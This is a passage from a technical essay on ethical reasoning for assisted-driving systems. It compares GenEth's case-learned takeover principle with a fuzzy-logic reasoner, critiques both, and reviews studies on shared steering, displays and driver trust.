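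5. It is at most one point worse on each of staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing harm.

The fifth clause protects the driver. In all six cases, taking control is two points worse on autonomy, so it can never meet this clause, while leaving the driver in charge often can. So to take over, the car needs a reason from one of the first four clauses.

An engineer can also trace each clause to the cases behind it. Clause 4 comes from the driver who greatly exceeds the speed limit, and its condition about harm comes from the trip to hospital. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that GenEth can justify a choice by comparing the two options' scores and citing the part of the principle that applied. A driver whose car has just taken over would have good reason to want such an explanation.

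### Comparing the principle with ethicists' answers

Anderson and Anderson checked GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which a machine passes if enough of its answers match those of ethicists. They used 28 multiple-choice dilemmas from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers, about 88%, matched GenEth's. At least three of the five agreed with GenEth on each dilemma, and all five did on 17. Treatment refusal was the most contested domain.

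About 60% of the questions, including six of the eight on driving, were cases that GenEth had learned from. One of the five ethicists also belonged to the project and agreed with GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. The result still suggests that outside ethicists broadly shared the project's judgements, but it gives little evidence of how the driving principle handles new situations.

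In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, objects to the test itself. He argues that counting matches ignores how bad the mismatches are, so a machine could agree with people 99% of the time and do something horrifying in the remaining 1%. He also thinks the high agreement was unsurprising because the dilemmas were easy.

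### A driver who swerves to avoid a person

The next case uses Anderson and Anderson's scoring but isn't one of their own. A person steps into the road, and the driver swerves into an empty neighbouring lane. The question is whether the car should take control and steer back.

If the car takes control, the scores are (0, 1, −1, 0, −1), because it would stay in its lane but endanger the person. If it leaves the driver in charge, the scores are (0, −1, 1, 0, 1). The collision score is 0 for both because Case 6 also counts hitting a person as harm rather than as a collision.

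| Comparison | Difference | Clause it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Take control minus don't | (0, 2, −2, 0, −2) | 1, staying in lane |
| Don't minus take control | (0, −2, 2, 0, 2) | 3, preventing harm |

Under the principle, taking control is therefore preferable because it keeps the car in its lane, but not taking control is also preferable because it protects the person.

A more generous reading is that the two actions are tied, since Anderson and Anderson allow actions to be equally preferable. But they also let the machine choose any action that ties for best, so the car would be allowed to steer back towards the person.

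This gap exists because none of the six cases requires the car to choose between staying in lane and keeping someone safe. Even in Case 1, which looks similar, the car would leave the lane whether or not it took control, so both actions have the same lane score. GenEth therefore added no condition about harm to clause 1, whereas it needed one in clause 4 to handle the trip to hospital.

The principle is also harsh on drivers who commit small offences. Suppose a driver is mildly over the speed limit, and the scores for speed are 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver in charge. The difference is (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), which meets clause 4, so taking control is preferable. Leaving the driver in charge meets no clause, because it is two points worse on speed. If the offence is so slight that the two actions differ by only one point on speed, the principle again endorses both. It never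 clearly favours leaving a speeding driver in charge unless there is another reason to do so, involving someone's safety, a collision or the lane.

Mild speeding was one of the two new driving questions in the test. Anderson and Anderson don't report GenEth's answer to it, only that most of the ethicists agreed with that answer. If GenEth used the scores above, at least three of the five thought a car should take over from a driver who is slightly over the limit. Arvan thinks many people would disagree, since they see nothing wrong with driving five miles an hour over the limit when it puts nobody at risk. A warning might suit this driver better than either option, but the driving problem doesn't include one.

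### Would more cases fix it?

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine it. They treat the principle's answers to new cases as provisional. GenEth can also suggest what type of case to add next.

Adding the swerve as a seventh case fixes that contradiction. GenEth would have to reject (0, 2, −2, 0, −2) and still accept Case 2, which is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The two differ only in harm, so clause 1 needs a limit on harm. The loosest limit that works is "at most one point worse on preventing harm".

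But the repaired principle still supports both actions if steering back is only one point worse on harm. It also supports both if the driver swerves around a fallen branch, because clause 2 then favours the driver and clause 1 favours the car. Each situation needs its own case.

The scores have few enough values to check every combination. Suppose taking control is always two points worse on autonomy, as in the six cases. Differences in collision, speed and harm can each take nine values, and differences in lane can take five, which makes 3,645 combinations. The original five clauses support only taking control in 515 combinations, only leaving the driver in charge in 555, and both in the remaining 2,575 (about 71%). Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, so contradictions might be far less common in a real car. Still, a developer could run this check in moments and ask ethicists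 about the contradictions before anyone drives the car.

The designer could instead avoid contradictions by giving each duty a weight, multiplying the differences by the weights and adding up the results. A positive total would favour the first action and a negative total the second, so the principle could never favour both. Anderson and Anderson rejected this approach because they had proved, in earlier work on medical ethics, that such weights can't capture every relationship between duties.

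But weights are enough for the six driving cases. Weights of 4 for collisions, 4 for lane, 3 for autonomy, 2 for speed and 5 for harm reproduce all six verdicts. They also leave the driver in charge in the swerve case and the mild speeding case, where the totals for taking control are −8 and −2. However, suitable weights are easy to find when the right answers are already known. If the lane's weight is 9 instead of 4, the six verdicts stay the same, but in the swerve case the car steers back towards the person. Six cases are too few to settle the principle in either form.

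Arvan doubts that more cases would be enough, because people disagree about the duties themselves. For example, a driver might deliberately leave the lane on an empty road to check for a mechanical fault. Arvan also imagines a distracted driver about to hit a car from behind and start a ten-car pile-up that could kill six people. The driver's car could prevent this by steering into the car alongside, killing three children who are friends of the family inside. Arvan predicts that GenEth would almost certainly choose to do this.

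That prediction looks too confident. Clauses 2 and 3 favour taking control, because fewer cars crash and fewer people die. But the car would have to leave its lane, so clause 1 favours leaving the driver in charge, and the principle again endorses both actions. Arvan's broader objection doesn't depend on this example. GenEth reduces harm to a number with a fixed meaning, which leaves out things like friendship and negligence. But a machine that could reinterpret "harm" might conclude that distracted drivers don't deserve protection.

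### From driving cases to robots

Researchers have taken the method furthest in robots that care for older people. Anderson and Anderson describe an early prototype in which a Nao, a small humanoid robot, reminded patients to take their medication. An overseer entered when each dose was due, how much harm could come from missing it, and how long that harm would take to develop. The robot adjusted its scores as time passed and used an ethical principle to choose its next action. Later work connected GenEth to a simulated Nao with six possible actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports using the approach in both a simulated and a real robot.

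These robots use the principle to choose the best action, which can mean going to help someone as well as refraining from harm. A car that took over from a sleeping driver would use its principle in the same way.

Other researchers have changed where the rules or cases come from. The system in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) starts with hand-written rules for clear situations and learns the missing ones through inductive logic programming. In a car, this would let engineers write the rule about swerving to avoid a person themselves instead of hoping that the system learns it from a case. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues draw cases from several ethical frameworks because people don't agree on a single correct moral theory.

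It may also be worth asking people other than ethicists. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, including specialists in law, human factors, motion planning and traffic psychology as well as ethics. From their answers came thirteen categories of reasons that a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, compared with GenEth's five duties for driving. More features would let GenEth distinguish more situations, but its cases would then have to cover many more combinations.

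Even a principle without contradictions would need accurate scores. Dennis and Fisher found that studies of ethical machines mostly used very simple methods to interpret the situation or supplied the information ready-made. Case 4 assumes that the car knows the driver is alone, can't change lanes and has a vehicle close behind. Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability to the part of the machine that calculates the scores. This omits much of the takeover problem, because the car has to act on a chance of harm that changes from moment to moment. Narayanan doubts that this kind of learning can cope with partial or inexact information, and also warns that a machine can learn the biases of whoever supplies its cases.

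## Weighing risk and the driver's freedom with fuzzy logic

Narayanan's 2019 proposal uses fuzzy logic to turn three sensor readings into a continuous judgement of whether the car should take control. A moving car needs a judgement that updates as its sensor readings change, whereas GenEth works from whole-number scores for a situation that somebody has already described.

The same sensors as in the 50 mph example measure distance, lane position and speed. Distance and lane position use a risk scale that runs up to 10, so a high distance reading means the vehicle ahead is close, and a high lane reading means the car is near the edge of its lane. Speed is in miles per hour.

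### Degrees of membership

In ordinary logic, a speed is either high-risk or it isn't. In fuzzy logic, it can belong partly to the set of high-risk speeds, with a membership between 0 and 1. Narayanan gives speeds up to 40 mph a high-risk membership of 0 and speeds from 80 mph upwards a membership of 1. Between the two, membership rises in a straight line:

high-risk membership = (speed − 40) / (80 − 40)

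At 70 mph the result is 0.75. The same speed also has a low-risk membership of 0.25, because membership in that set falls as membership in the other rises.

Membership measures how well a description fits, so a membership of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance of a crash. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a care robot that has to judge whether someone is dressed before it opens the curtains. In winter the person is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but a sundress counts as fully dressed, with a value of 1, while socks score only 0.1.

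Fuzzy rules use these degrees as their conditions. A rule that joins several conditions with "and" applies, or "fires", only as strongly as its weakest condition.

### Two reasoners and a controller

Narayanan splits the moral question into two parts. One reasoner evaluates whether taking control is right, meaning that the car has a duty to do it. Another evaluates whether taking control is good, given its effect on the driver's autonomy. A controller combines the two results.

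| Part | Principle for taking control | Principle against taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong reasoner | If distance, lane and speed are all high-risk, taking control is right | If all three are low-risk, taking control is wrong |
| Good/bad reasoner | If all three are high-risk, taking control is good | If all three are low-risk, taking control is bad |
| Controller | If taking control is right and good, take control | If taking control is wrong and bad, don't |

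Narayanan calls the controller's two principles "virtuous". In virtue ethics, a virtue is a trait that helps something fulfil its function, and the controller's function is to weigh duties and consequences rationally. All six principles are meant to be indisputable.

Each conclusion, such as "taking control is right", has its own curve on a scale from 1 to 10. The software cuts each curve off at the strength with which its principle fired, merges the curves, and takes the centroid, or balance point, of the resulting shape as the part's output. A controller output below 5 means there is no virtuous reason to take over, 6 or more means taking over is the virtuous choice, and anything in between is "grey".

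### Working through some states

The following calculations use Narayanan's published settings but don't appear in the paper. Suppose the distance risk is 8, the lane risk is 9 and the speed is 70 mph.

1. The high-risk memberships are 1 for distance, 1 for lane and 0.75 for speed.
2. The weakest is 0.75, so "taking control is right" fires at 0.75, and so does "taking control is good". The opposite principles don't fire, because a distance risk of 8 has a low-risk membership of 0.
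3. The right/wrong reasoner's output is about 7.6 and the good/bad reasoner's is about 6.8.
4. The controller's output is about 6.5, which favours taking control.

If the lane risk is 2 instead, the driver is tailgating in the middle of the lane. The principles for taking control don't fire because the lane is no longer high-risk, and the principles against don't fire because the distance still isn't low-risk. When no principle fires, the output goes to the middle of its range, according to MathWorks' manual page *Fuzzy Logic Controller*, which covers the family of software that Narayanan used. On a scale from 1 to 10, the middle is 5.5. The controller receives 5.5 from both reasoners, so its two principles fire equally at 0.5 and cancel out, and its output is again 5.5.

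Narayanan interprets the grey verdict as a sign of mitigating circumstances, such as a low speed or a low risk of leaving the lane. For the tailgater, however, it means only that no principle applied. A driver about to hit the vehicle ahead gets the same verdict at any speed if the car is well centred.

| Distance risk | Lane risk | Speed | First-level principles that fire | Controller's output |
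|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 70 mph | For taking control, at 0.75 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 41 mph | For taking control, at 0.025 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 40 mph | None | 5.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 70 mph | None | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 85 mph | None | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 mph | Against taking control, at 1 | 4.6 |

The second and third rows are surprising for a method based on degrees. One extra mile per hour moves the verdict from grey to taking control, but the next 29 make almost no difference. When only one principle fires, a weaker firing lowers the shape but hardly moves its balance point. The output therefore depends mostly on which principles fire, and very little on how strongly they fire.

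Three readings that can each be high-risk or low-risk give eight combinations, and the principles cover two of them. Partial memberships extend this coverage slightly, but neither principle applies in about half of the full range of readings. The principles are uncontroversial because they address only the extremes. People are more likely to disagree about the other six combinations, such as when a driver is too close but otherwise driving well.

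### What the simulation showed

Narayanan ran the system through artificial signals rather than recorded traffic. Over ten units of time, the speed went through one full cycle between 0 and 100 mph, the lane reading through two cycles and the distance reading through four. This produced 308 samples:

| Verdict | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No virtuous reason to take over | 227 | 73.7% |
| Grey | 20 | 6.5% |
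| Taking over is virtuous | 61 | 19.8% |

These are shares of samples, not of driving time. The software sampled more often when the model was changing quickly. That may be one reason grey is so rare here, since its output is always 5.5.

A rule-learning program then found rules that reproduced the three verdicts for all 308 samples. When it learned from nine tenths of the samples and classified the rest, it was also right every time. The rule for taking over requires a distance risk between 5 and 10, a lane risk of at least 8, and a speed of at least 66 mph. The rule for grey requires both reasoners' outputs to be exactly 5.5, which fits the explanation that no principle had fired.

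The perfect score shows that the learned rules are consistent with the model. The controller had calculated every verdict from the two reasoners' outputs, and the learning program received those outputs along with the sensor readings, so its task was to recover that calculation. If a designer decided that high-risk speeds begin at 90 mph, the program could learn the new verdicts just as well, and the car would leave many more drivers alone.

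To judge whether any of the 61 takeovers would have been morally correct, someone would have to compare the model's verdicts with evidence from outside the model, such as the judgements of ethicists or drivers, or outcomes on real roads. Assadi and Inverardi say that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions remain unexplored.

Narayanan argues that a system that generates its own training data is less likely to pick up human prejudices. But the data still reflect every choice the designer made. For example, Narayanan's settings treat 40 mph as entirely low-risk, which is reasonable on a motorway but not outside a school. Narayanan says the settings are for demonstration and that designers should choose their own.

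### Does it respect the driver's autonomy?

The good/bad reasoner is meant to protect the driver's autonomy, but none of its inputs describes the driver, so it can't tell whether a driver at 50 mph is asleep or about to overtake. Taking control would interfere with a deliberate choice only if the driver is about to overtake.

The design's second problem is that, with the published settings, the system can't conclude that taking control would be right but bad, which is the conflict the good/bad reasoner was supposed to detect. Both reasoners use the same three readings, the same membership functions for them, and matching conditions, so their corresponding principles always fire with equal strength. Only the curves for their conclusions differ, and with those settings both outputs are always above 5.5, both below it, or both exactly 5.5. Without the good/bad reasoner, the controller's output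 would still fall on the same side of 5.5.

This also undermines Narayanan's attempt to determine which reasoner matters more. In a cluster analysis, the controller's output was closer to the right/wrong reasoner, while in a regression the good/bad reasoner had the most influence. Since the two reasoners are rescaled versions of the same signal, we can learn little about duty or autonomy from either result. The labels may also be swapped, because the good/bad values in the learned rules match what the published settings produce for right/wrong, and vice versa.

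The architecture itself doesn't have this limit. Narayanan notes that the reasoners needn't share their inputs, and in a second experiment they don't. In that experiment, a car can't stop in time for a pedestrian, and swerving would probably kill someone on the pavement. One reasoner takes the risk of death from each manoeuvre as its input and the other takes the pedestrian's age, so their outputs can disagree. The learned rules tend to favour swerving for pedestrians under 20 and going straight on for those over 30. Separate inputs solve the technical problem, though many people would dispute the principle about age.

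For takeovers, the driver's condition is the obvious separate input. Similarly, Assadi and Inverardi's robot estimates a person's distress from age, heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, and it opens the curtains for someone who is undressed only if the distress score is above 0.6.

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a framework for cars that includes both driver and vehicle. For a road of fixed complexity, they calculate a cumulative deficit:

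cumulative deficit = vehicle deficit + driver deficit − 1

Each deficit on the right runs from 0 (fully able to drive) to 1 (unable to contribute). Suppose the car's deficit is 0.6. With an alert driver whose deficit is 0.2, the total is −0.2, so the two have more than enough capacity between them. If the driver falls asleep on the same road, the driver's deficit rises to 1 and the total to 0.6, and the car should already be acting to prevent an accident, for example by making a safety stop. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need reliable ways to estimate these quantities.

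The reason for an override also seems to matter to drivers. In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues put 24 people in a driving simulator where the car overrode them twice. Once it braked and steered to avoid a speeding police car. The other time it braked hard and turned left because the driver, busy with a phone task, was about to miss a turning. All but one participant wanted the safety function in their own car, but opinions on the turning function were mixed, and people tried to steer, brake or accelerate against it.

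Their support for safety overrides was less firm than it sounds. When Maurer and colleagues asked more abstractly about giving the car control in critical situations, only eight participants were in favour. Nearly all of them described themselves as keen on technology, and the safety override had just prevented a crash. They might react differently to a car that intervened by mistake. Still, a reasoner that is meant to respect the driver's autonomy should be able to distinguish preventing a crash from correcting a route, and Narayanan's has no input that represents why the car is taking over.

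### Giving control back

Narayanan derives the hand-back rule from the same three verdicts. The car may return control when the verdict changes to "no virtuous reason to take over".

Suppose a car takes over from a driver who has fallen asleep. It moves back to the centre of the lane and slows down until the gap is safe. All three readings are now low-risk, so under the rule the car hands back control, possibly at almost 80 mph, while the driver is still asleep. The car drifts, the rule's output changes, and the car takes over again. The rule returns control when the danger ends, but here the car itself removed the danger, and the driver's condition, which was the reason for taking over, has not changed.

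A driver who is awake isn't necessarily ready to take back control. In Maurer and colleagues' safety scenario, most participants in the group that heard only a beep kept pressing the accelerator while the car was avoiding the collision. If the car returned control at that moment, it could surge forward. Participants were also unsure whether they were allowed to take over, and one asked, "may I now drive again?"

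The rule also doesn't cover a car that has taken over and then moves from danger into a grey state. And it applies when the verdict goes from grey to safe even if the driver has been in control the whole time, so the car needs to keep track of who is driving. A usable version would at least require the safe verdict to last for a while and the driver to be ready.

In *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, Narayanan (2023) also raises the possibility that a machine hands control back "in case of moral indecision". This could be dangerous if indecision includes the grey verdict. A car that had taken over close behind a lorry could centre itself in the lane, reach a grey state because no principle covered its situation, and return control with the lorry still just ahead. The same review warns against handing back control when the driver no longer has time to react.

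### Connecting the reasoner to the car

Narayanan suggests three ways to connect the ethical reasoner to the system that drives the car:

- **Zero coupling.** The reasoner comments on the car's behaviour but doesn't affect it. Engineers can study the comments afterwards.
- **Parallel coupling.** The car combines the reasoner's output with the driving system's output before it acts.
- **Serial coupling.** The driving system sends its proposed action to the reasoner, and the car does nothing without ethical approval.

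In the case of the tailgater at 70 mph, the driving system calls for hard braking and the reasoner's verdict is grey. With zero coupling, the car brakes and engineers have to investigate the verdict later. With serial coupling, someone must decide beforehand what grey means. If it counts as a refusal, the reasoner blocks braking that might prevent a crash. If it counts as approval, the reasoner allows any action the driving system proposes across about half the range of readings. Parallel coupling has the same difficulty, and Narayanan doesn't specify how the car should combine the two outputs.

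Of the three, only zero coupling seems safe for the reasoner as published. It would also let engineers compare the reasoner's verdicts with what drivers did and what happened next, which would provide the evidence that the simulation lacks.

Designers could also assign an action to the middle verdict. The controller in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* accepts the driver's acceleration when it predicts no hazard, alerts the driver when the risk is low, and overrides the driver only when the risk is high. For the tailgater, an alert would be much better than either taking control or doing nothing.

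Whatever the coupling, the car should distinguish a balanced judgement from no judgement at all. MathWorks' software can report how strongly each rule fired, so a car could log "no principle applied" instead of 5.5. By default the software also warns when no rule fires, but only in one simulation mode, so code generated for a real car would presumably output 5.5 without warning.

### Compared with learning from cases

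Anderson and Anderson's six driving cases allow a rough comparison of the fuzzy reasoner with GenEth. The sensor readings below are assumed, including that the driver in Case 1 is travelling faster than 40 mph and that both speeding drivers are travelling at least 80 mph.

| Case | Distance | Lane | Ethicists' choice | Fuzzy reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | High risk | High risk | Leave the driver in charge | Take control |
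| 2. Weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Low risk | High risk | Take control | Grey |
| 3. Speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Low risk | Low risk | Leave the driver in charge | Grey |
| 4. Brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | High risk | Low risk | Take control | Grey |
| 5. Greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Low risk | Low risk | Take control | Grey |
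| 6. Hasn't begun to brake for a person ahead | High risk | Low risk | Take control | Grey |

The fuzzy reasoner matches none of the ethicists' choices, and in Case 1 it takes control from a driver who is avoiding an obstacle. The comparison favours GenEth because GenEth learned from these cases, but the cases are ordinary enough that any takeover principle should handle most of them.

More principles would help with some cases. For example, "If distance and speed are high-risk, taking control is right" would cover Case 6 at a high enough speed. No principle could separate Cases 3 and 5, because the three readings are the same in both and the reasoner has no input for the speed limit or the hospital.

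Narayanan's objections to learning from cases are only partly right. GenEth scores features in whole-number degrees, even the driver's autonomy, so the objection that features must be either present or absent is wrong. Fuzzy membership does follow a changing sensor reading more smoothly than whole numbers can. Narayanan also objects that every feature needs a value, but the fuzzy reasoner likewise needs all three of its readings. It can work with a vague category like "high risk" but not with a broken lane sensor. The objection about bias applies to both methods, since ethicists choose GenEth's cases and a designer chooses the fuzzy reasoner's thresholds.

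The evidence for GenEth is stronger than for the fuzzy reasoner because outside ethicists mostly agreed with GenEth's answers, although many of the test questions came from its training cases. GenEth's principle often fails by supporting both options, whereas the fuzzy reasoner often fails because it has no principle that applies.

The two methods could work together. Principles drawn from ethicists' cases could cover the six combinations that the fuzzy reasoner leaves out, and fuzzy membership functions could calculate the degrees that someone would otherwise have to provide to GenEth. The car would still need sensors for whatever the ethicists considered relevant, starting with the driver.

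## Showing the driver what the machine sees and intends

A car that decides whether to take control has information the driver could use, such as which objects it has detected and where it plans to steer. Showing the driver some of this information makes the car more predictable and gives the driver a chance to notice a mistake before the car acts on it.

The most basic thing to show the driver is whether the automation is on, and drivers can be mistaken even about this. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of groups riding in a Tesla Model X, an experimenter asked a driver to turn the autopilot back on, but the driver had thought it was already on.

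### From an estimate to an expectation

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. Information has to pass through several steps before it helps the driver:

1. The car's software detects a shape and estimates, say, a 60% chance that it is a person.
2. The car plans a path and speed for the next few seconds.
3. It turns some of this into a signal, such as a box around the pedestrian on the windscreen, a tone, or a force on the steering wheel.
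4. The driver notices the signal and forms an expectation, for example that the car will slow down.
5. The driver compares this expectation with the road and the car's behaviour, and takes over if something doesn't fit.

The process can fail at the first step, because the car can estimate its uncertainty only about things it has detected. If the software misses the pedestrian, it has no estimate to display. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, call this a silent failure, in which the car keeps driving without responding to a hazard or giving a warning. The driver then has to notice that the display shows no box around the pedestrian, or that the planned path runs through them.

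It can also fail at the fourth step, because drivers interpret similar signals differently. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes two earlier experiments on displaying uncertainty. A simple human-like symbol increased people's trust in the car. Abstract bars reduced trust, but people who saw them took control sooner. An abstract symbol can also hide the source of the uncertainty, since a half-full bar looks the same whether the problem is fog or a faded lane line.

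### Fridman's prototype

Fridman's prototype car relied entirely on cameras. It showed the driver its view of the road, including lanes and other road users, and how uncertain its neural networks were about them. It also monitored the driver 30 times a second and combined everything it sensed into one estimate of risk. The estimate rose, for example, when a driver who was steering kept glancing at a smartphone, or when the car was steering near a pedestrian.

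Fridman says he learned from building the car that this view of the world is more powerful than warnings or vague signals about uncertainty. But drawing the view can take more computing power than the perception itself.

While the main system drove, the prototype also ran a separate neural network, trained on human steering, that computed its own steering for the same situation. Fridman calls this arrangement "arguing machines" and also tried it with Tesla's Autopilot as the main system. A disagreement between the two systems is a reason to involve the driver. If one would steer slightly left and the other sharply right, at least one is probably wrong, and the car can warn the driver without determining which.

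Comparing the outputs of two systems can catch errors that a confidence estimate misses, since a network can be confident and wrong. But if both systems were trained on similar roads, they may overlook the same object and agree. They may also disagree when both are right, for example about which side to pass an obstacle on. The designer has to choose how large a disagreement justifies a warning. A lower threshold catches more dangers but causes more false alarms.

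### Steering through forces the driver can feel

A car can also communicate through the steering wheel. In haptic shared control, the driver and the machine steer together by both applying forces to the wheel. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argue in *Haptic shared control* that this gives drivers continuous feedback about the automation while leaving them with final authority.

The car first calculates the steering angle it considers best. It then pulls the wheel towards that angle like a spring:

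T = K(θ* − θ)

Here T is the torque, or twisting force, that the car applies, θ* is its preferred angle, θ is the wheel's actual angle, and K is the stiffness of the spring. If the driver pushes with torque D, the wheel settles where the two balance, at θ = θ* + D/K. (This leaves out the wheel's own resistance.)

Suppose the car plans to go straight ahead, so θ* is 0, and the driver wants to move left to give a lorry more room. The stiffness determines how hard it is for the driver to steer left.

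| Stiffness K (N·m per degree) | Where the wheel settles if the driver pushes with 2 N·m | Torque the driver needs to hold the wheel at 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20° | 1 N·m |
| 0.2 | 10° | 2 N·m |
| 0.4 | 5° | 4 N·m |
| 0.8 | 2.5° | 8 N·m |

The driver steers alone when the wheel's stiffness is zero, and the car in effect steers alone when the stiffness is very high. In between, the car can signal danger by stiffening the wheel, which the driver feels without looking away from the road.

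Limiting the guidance torque keeps the driver in charge. The simulators in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) and *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) limited this torque to 5 N·m, so drivers could always overrule the guidance by pushing harder. In the last row of the table, this limit would reduce the torque the driver needs from 8 N·m to 5 N·m.

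In one experiment that Abbink and colleagues review, guidance of this kind improved lane-following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29%. But when drivers had to leave the lane to avoid an object, those with guidance worked harder and hit more objects than those without it, because the spring pulled them back towards the object.

The simplest solution is to switch the guidance off when the driver indicates or steers. Abbink and colleagues object that drivers sometimes forget to indicate, and that the guidance then stays off until they switch it on again. They propose that the car instead change its preferred path when the driver pushes firmly towards another lane. This feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator makes the hill less steep.

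In another version, for sudden obstacles, K can become negative around the angle that leads to a crash. If K is −0.2 and the driver turns the wheel 5° to the left, the car adds 1 N·m of torque to the left. If the driver turns right, it adds torque to the right. The driver therefore chooses which way to steer, and the car speeds up the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less often than drivers steering manually, and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

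These results don't show that shared steering is better than a system that switches off, because the comparison was with manual driving. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that most such studies have this limitation, and that researchers often assume the automation is perfect. This assumption matters because drivers may follow the wheel, which helps only while the guidance is right. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), a simulator experiment with 18 people, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and go along with guidance of a fixed strength.

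### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

A driver can watch the road with their hands on the wheel and still be wrong about what the car will do. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track with 106 drivers in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. After supervising a highly reliable system for half an hour, the drivers saw the vehicle in front swerve away to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in their lane. Of the 76 drivers in two of the three experiments, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

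Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers again in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The object came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared with about 3 seconds left. The test car, travelling at up to 70 km/h, neither braked nor warned the driver. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

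Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Yet before the drive, the researchers had explained that the system had limits and that drivers might have to intervene for objects in the lane.

| Group | Crashed |
|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Could take their hands off | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Met a stationary car | 8 of 30 (27%) |
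| Met a garbage bag | 13 of 46 (28%) |
| Trusted the car to handle the object | 21 of 46 (46%) |
| Didn't trust the car to handle it | 0 of 26 (0%) |

Drivers hit the stationary car about as often as the garbage bag, so the fact that they might reasonably have thought the bag was harmless doesn't explain the crashes. Trust is the clearest difference between the groups, but the researchers asked about it after the event, so the outcome could have influenced the answers.

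Better instructions may not be enough. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, trained 96 drivers to expect either a more or a less capable steering system, regardless of what their car could do. On public roads, those who expected a more capable system took their hands off the wheel more often. But on a test track, the training made no difference to how quickly drivers responded when the car left its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead. Several let the car's adaptive cruise control brake for the slow vehicle.

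The surprise had more effect than the training. Afterwards, drivers in every group were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

### Displays that reveal a missed hazard

The drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track needed to know that the car wasn't going to avoid the object in front of them. A display of the planned path can show this, because the path runs through the object.

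*Improvement of driver active interventions during automated driving by displaying trajectory pointers* (Ono, Sasaki and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator test of these pointers. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the displays reduced collisions by 56–90%. Drivers using the better of two designs took hold of the wheel with an average of 4.02 seconds left before a collision, compared with 2.20 seconds with the other.

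Wang and colleagues ran a more detailed test with 48 drivers, each of whom faced six silent failures in a simulator. One group had no display, a second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw a green line marking the car's path over the next 3 to 5 seconds, and a fourth saw both. When the car failed, the hazard had no box, the green line ran into it, or both.

| Display | Awareness of the situation, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
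|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Path | No significant difference | 16 points higher |
| Boxes and path | No significant difference | 21 points higher |

The average scores across all groups were 5.2 for awareness and 46 for trust.

Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the failures. The type of display had no significant direct effect on this, but drivers who were more aware of the situation took over more often and sooner. Each extra point of awareness was associated with about 0.16 seconds more time to spare. If that relationship is causal, the boxes would give a driver about a tenth of a second more, or two metres at 50 mph. Driving at night reduced the time to spare by almost 0.6 seconds.

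This is a much smaller benefit than Ono and colleagues' results suggest. That may be because all of Wang and colleagues' drivers had practised a silent failure beforehand, so even those without a display knew that the car could miss things. The study also had only 12 drivers per display, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Letting drivers experience the limits

Drivers can also learn a car's limits by having to take over when it reaches them. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people drove the same simulated city commute five times. For 22 of them, the car handled everything. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive, at places such as a difficult left turn, and gave a takeover request four seconds before the automation switched off.

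Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed silently in both groups. It ignored a 10 km/h sign and kept going towards a construction barrier.

| | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the study | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Had not intervened by the time they passed the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
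| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the limits reacted significantly faster, though there were too few crashes to compare. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide because the groups took part in separate studies several months apart. The group with announced limits also reported lower trust before its first drive, so experiencing the limits can't explain the whole difference in trust.

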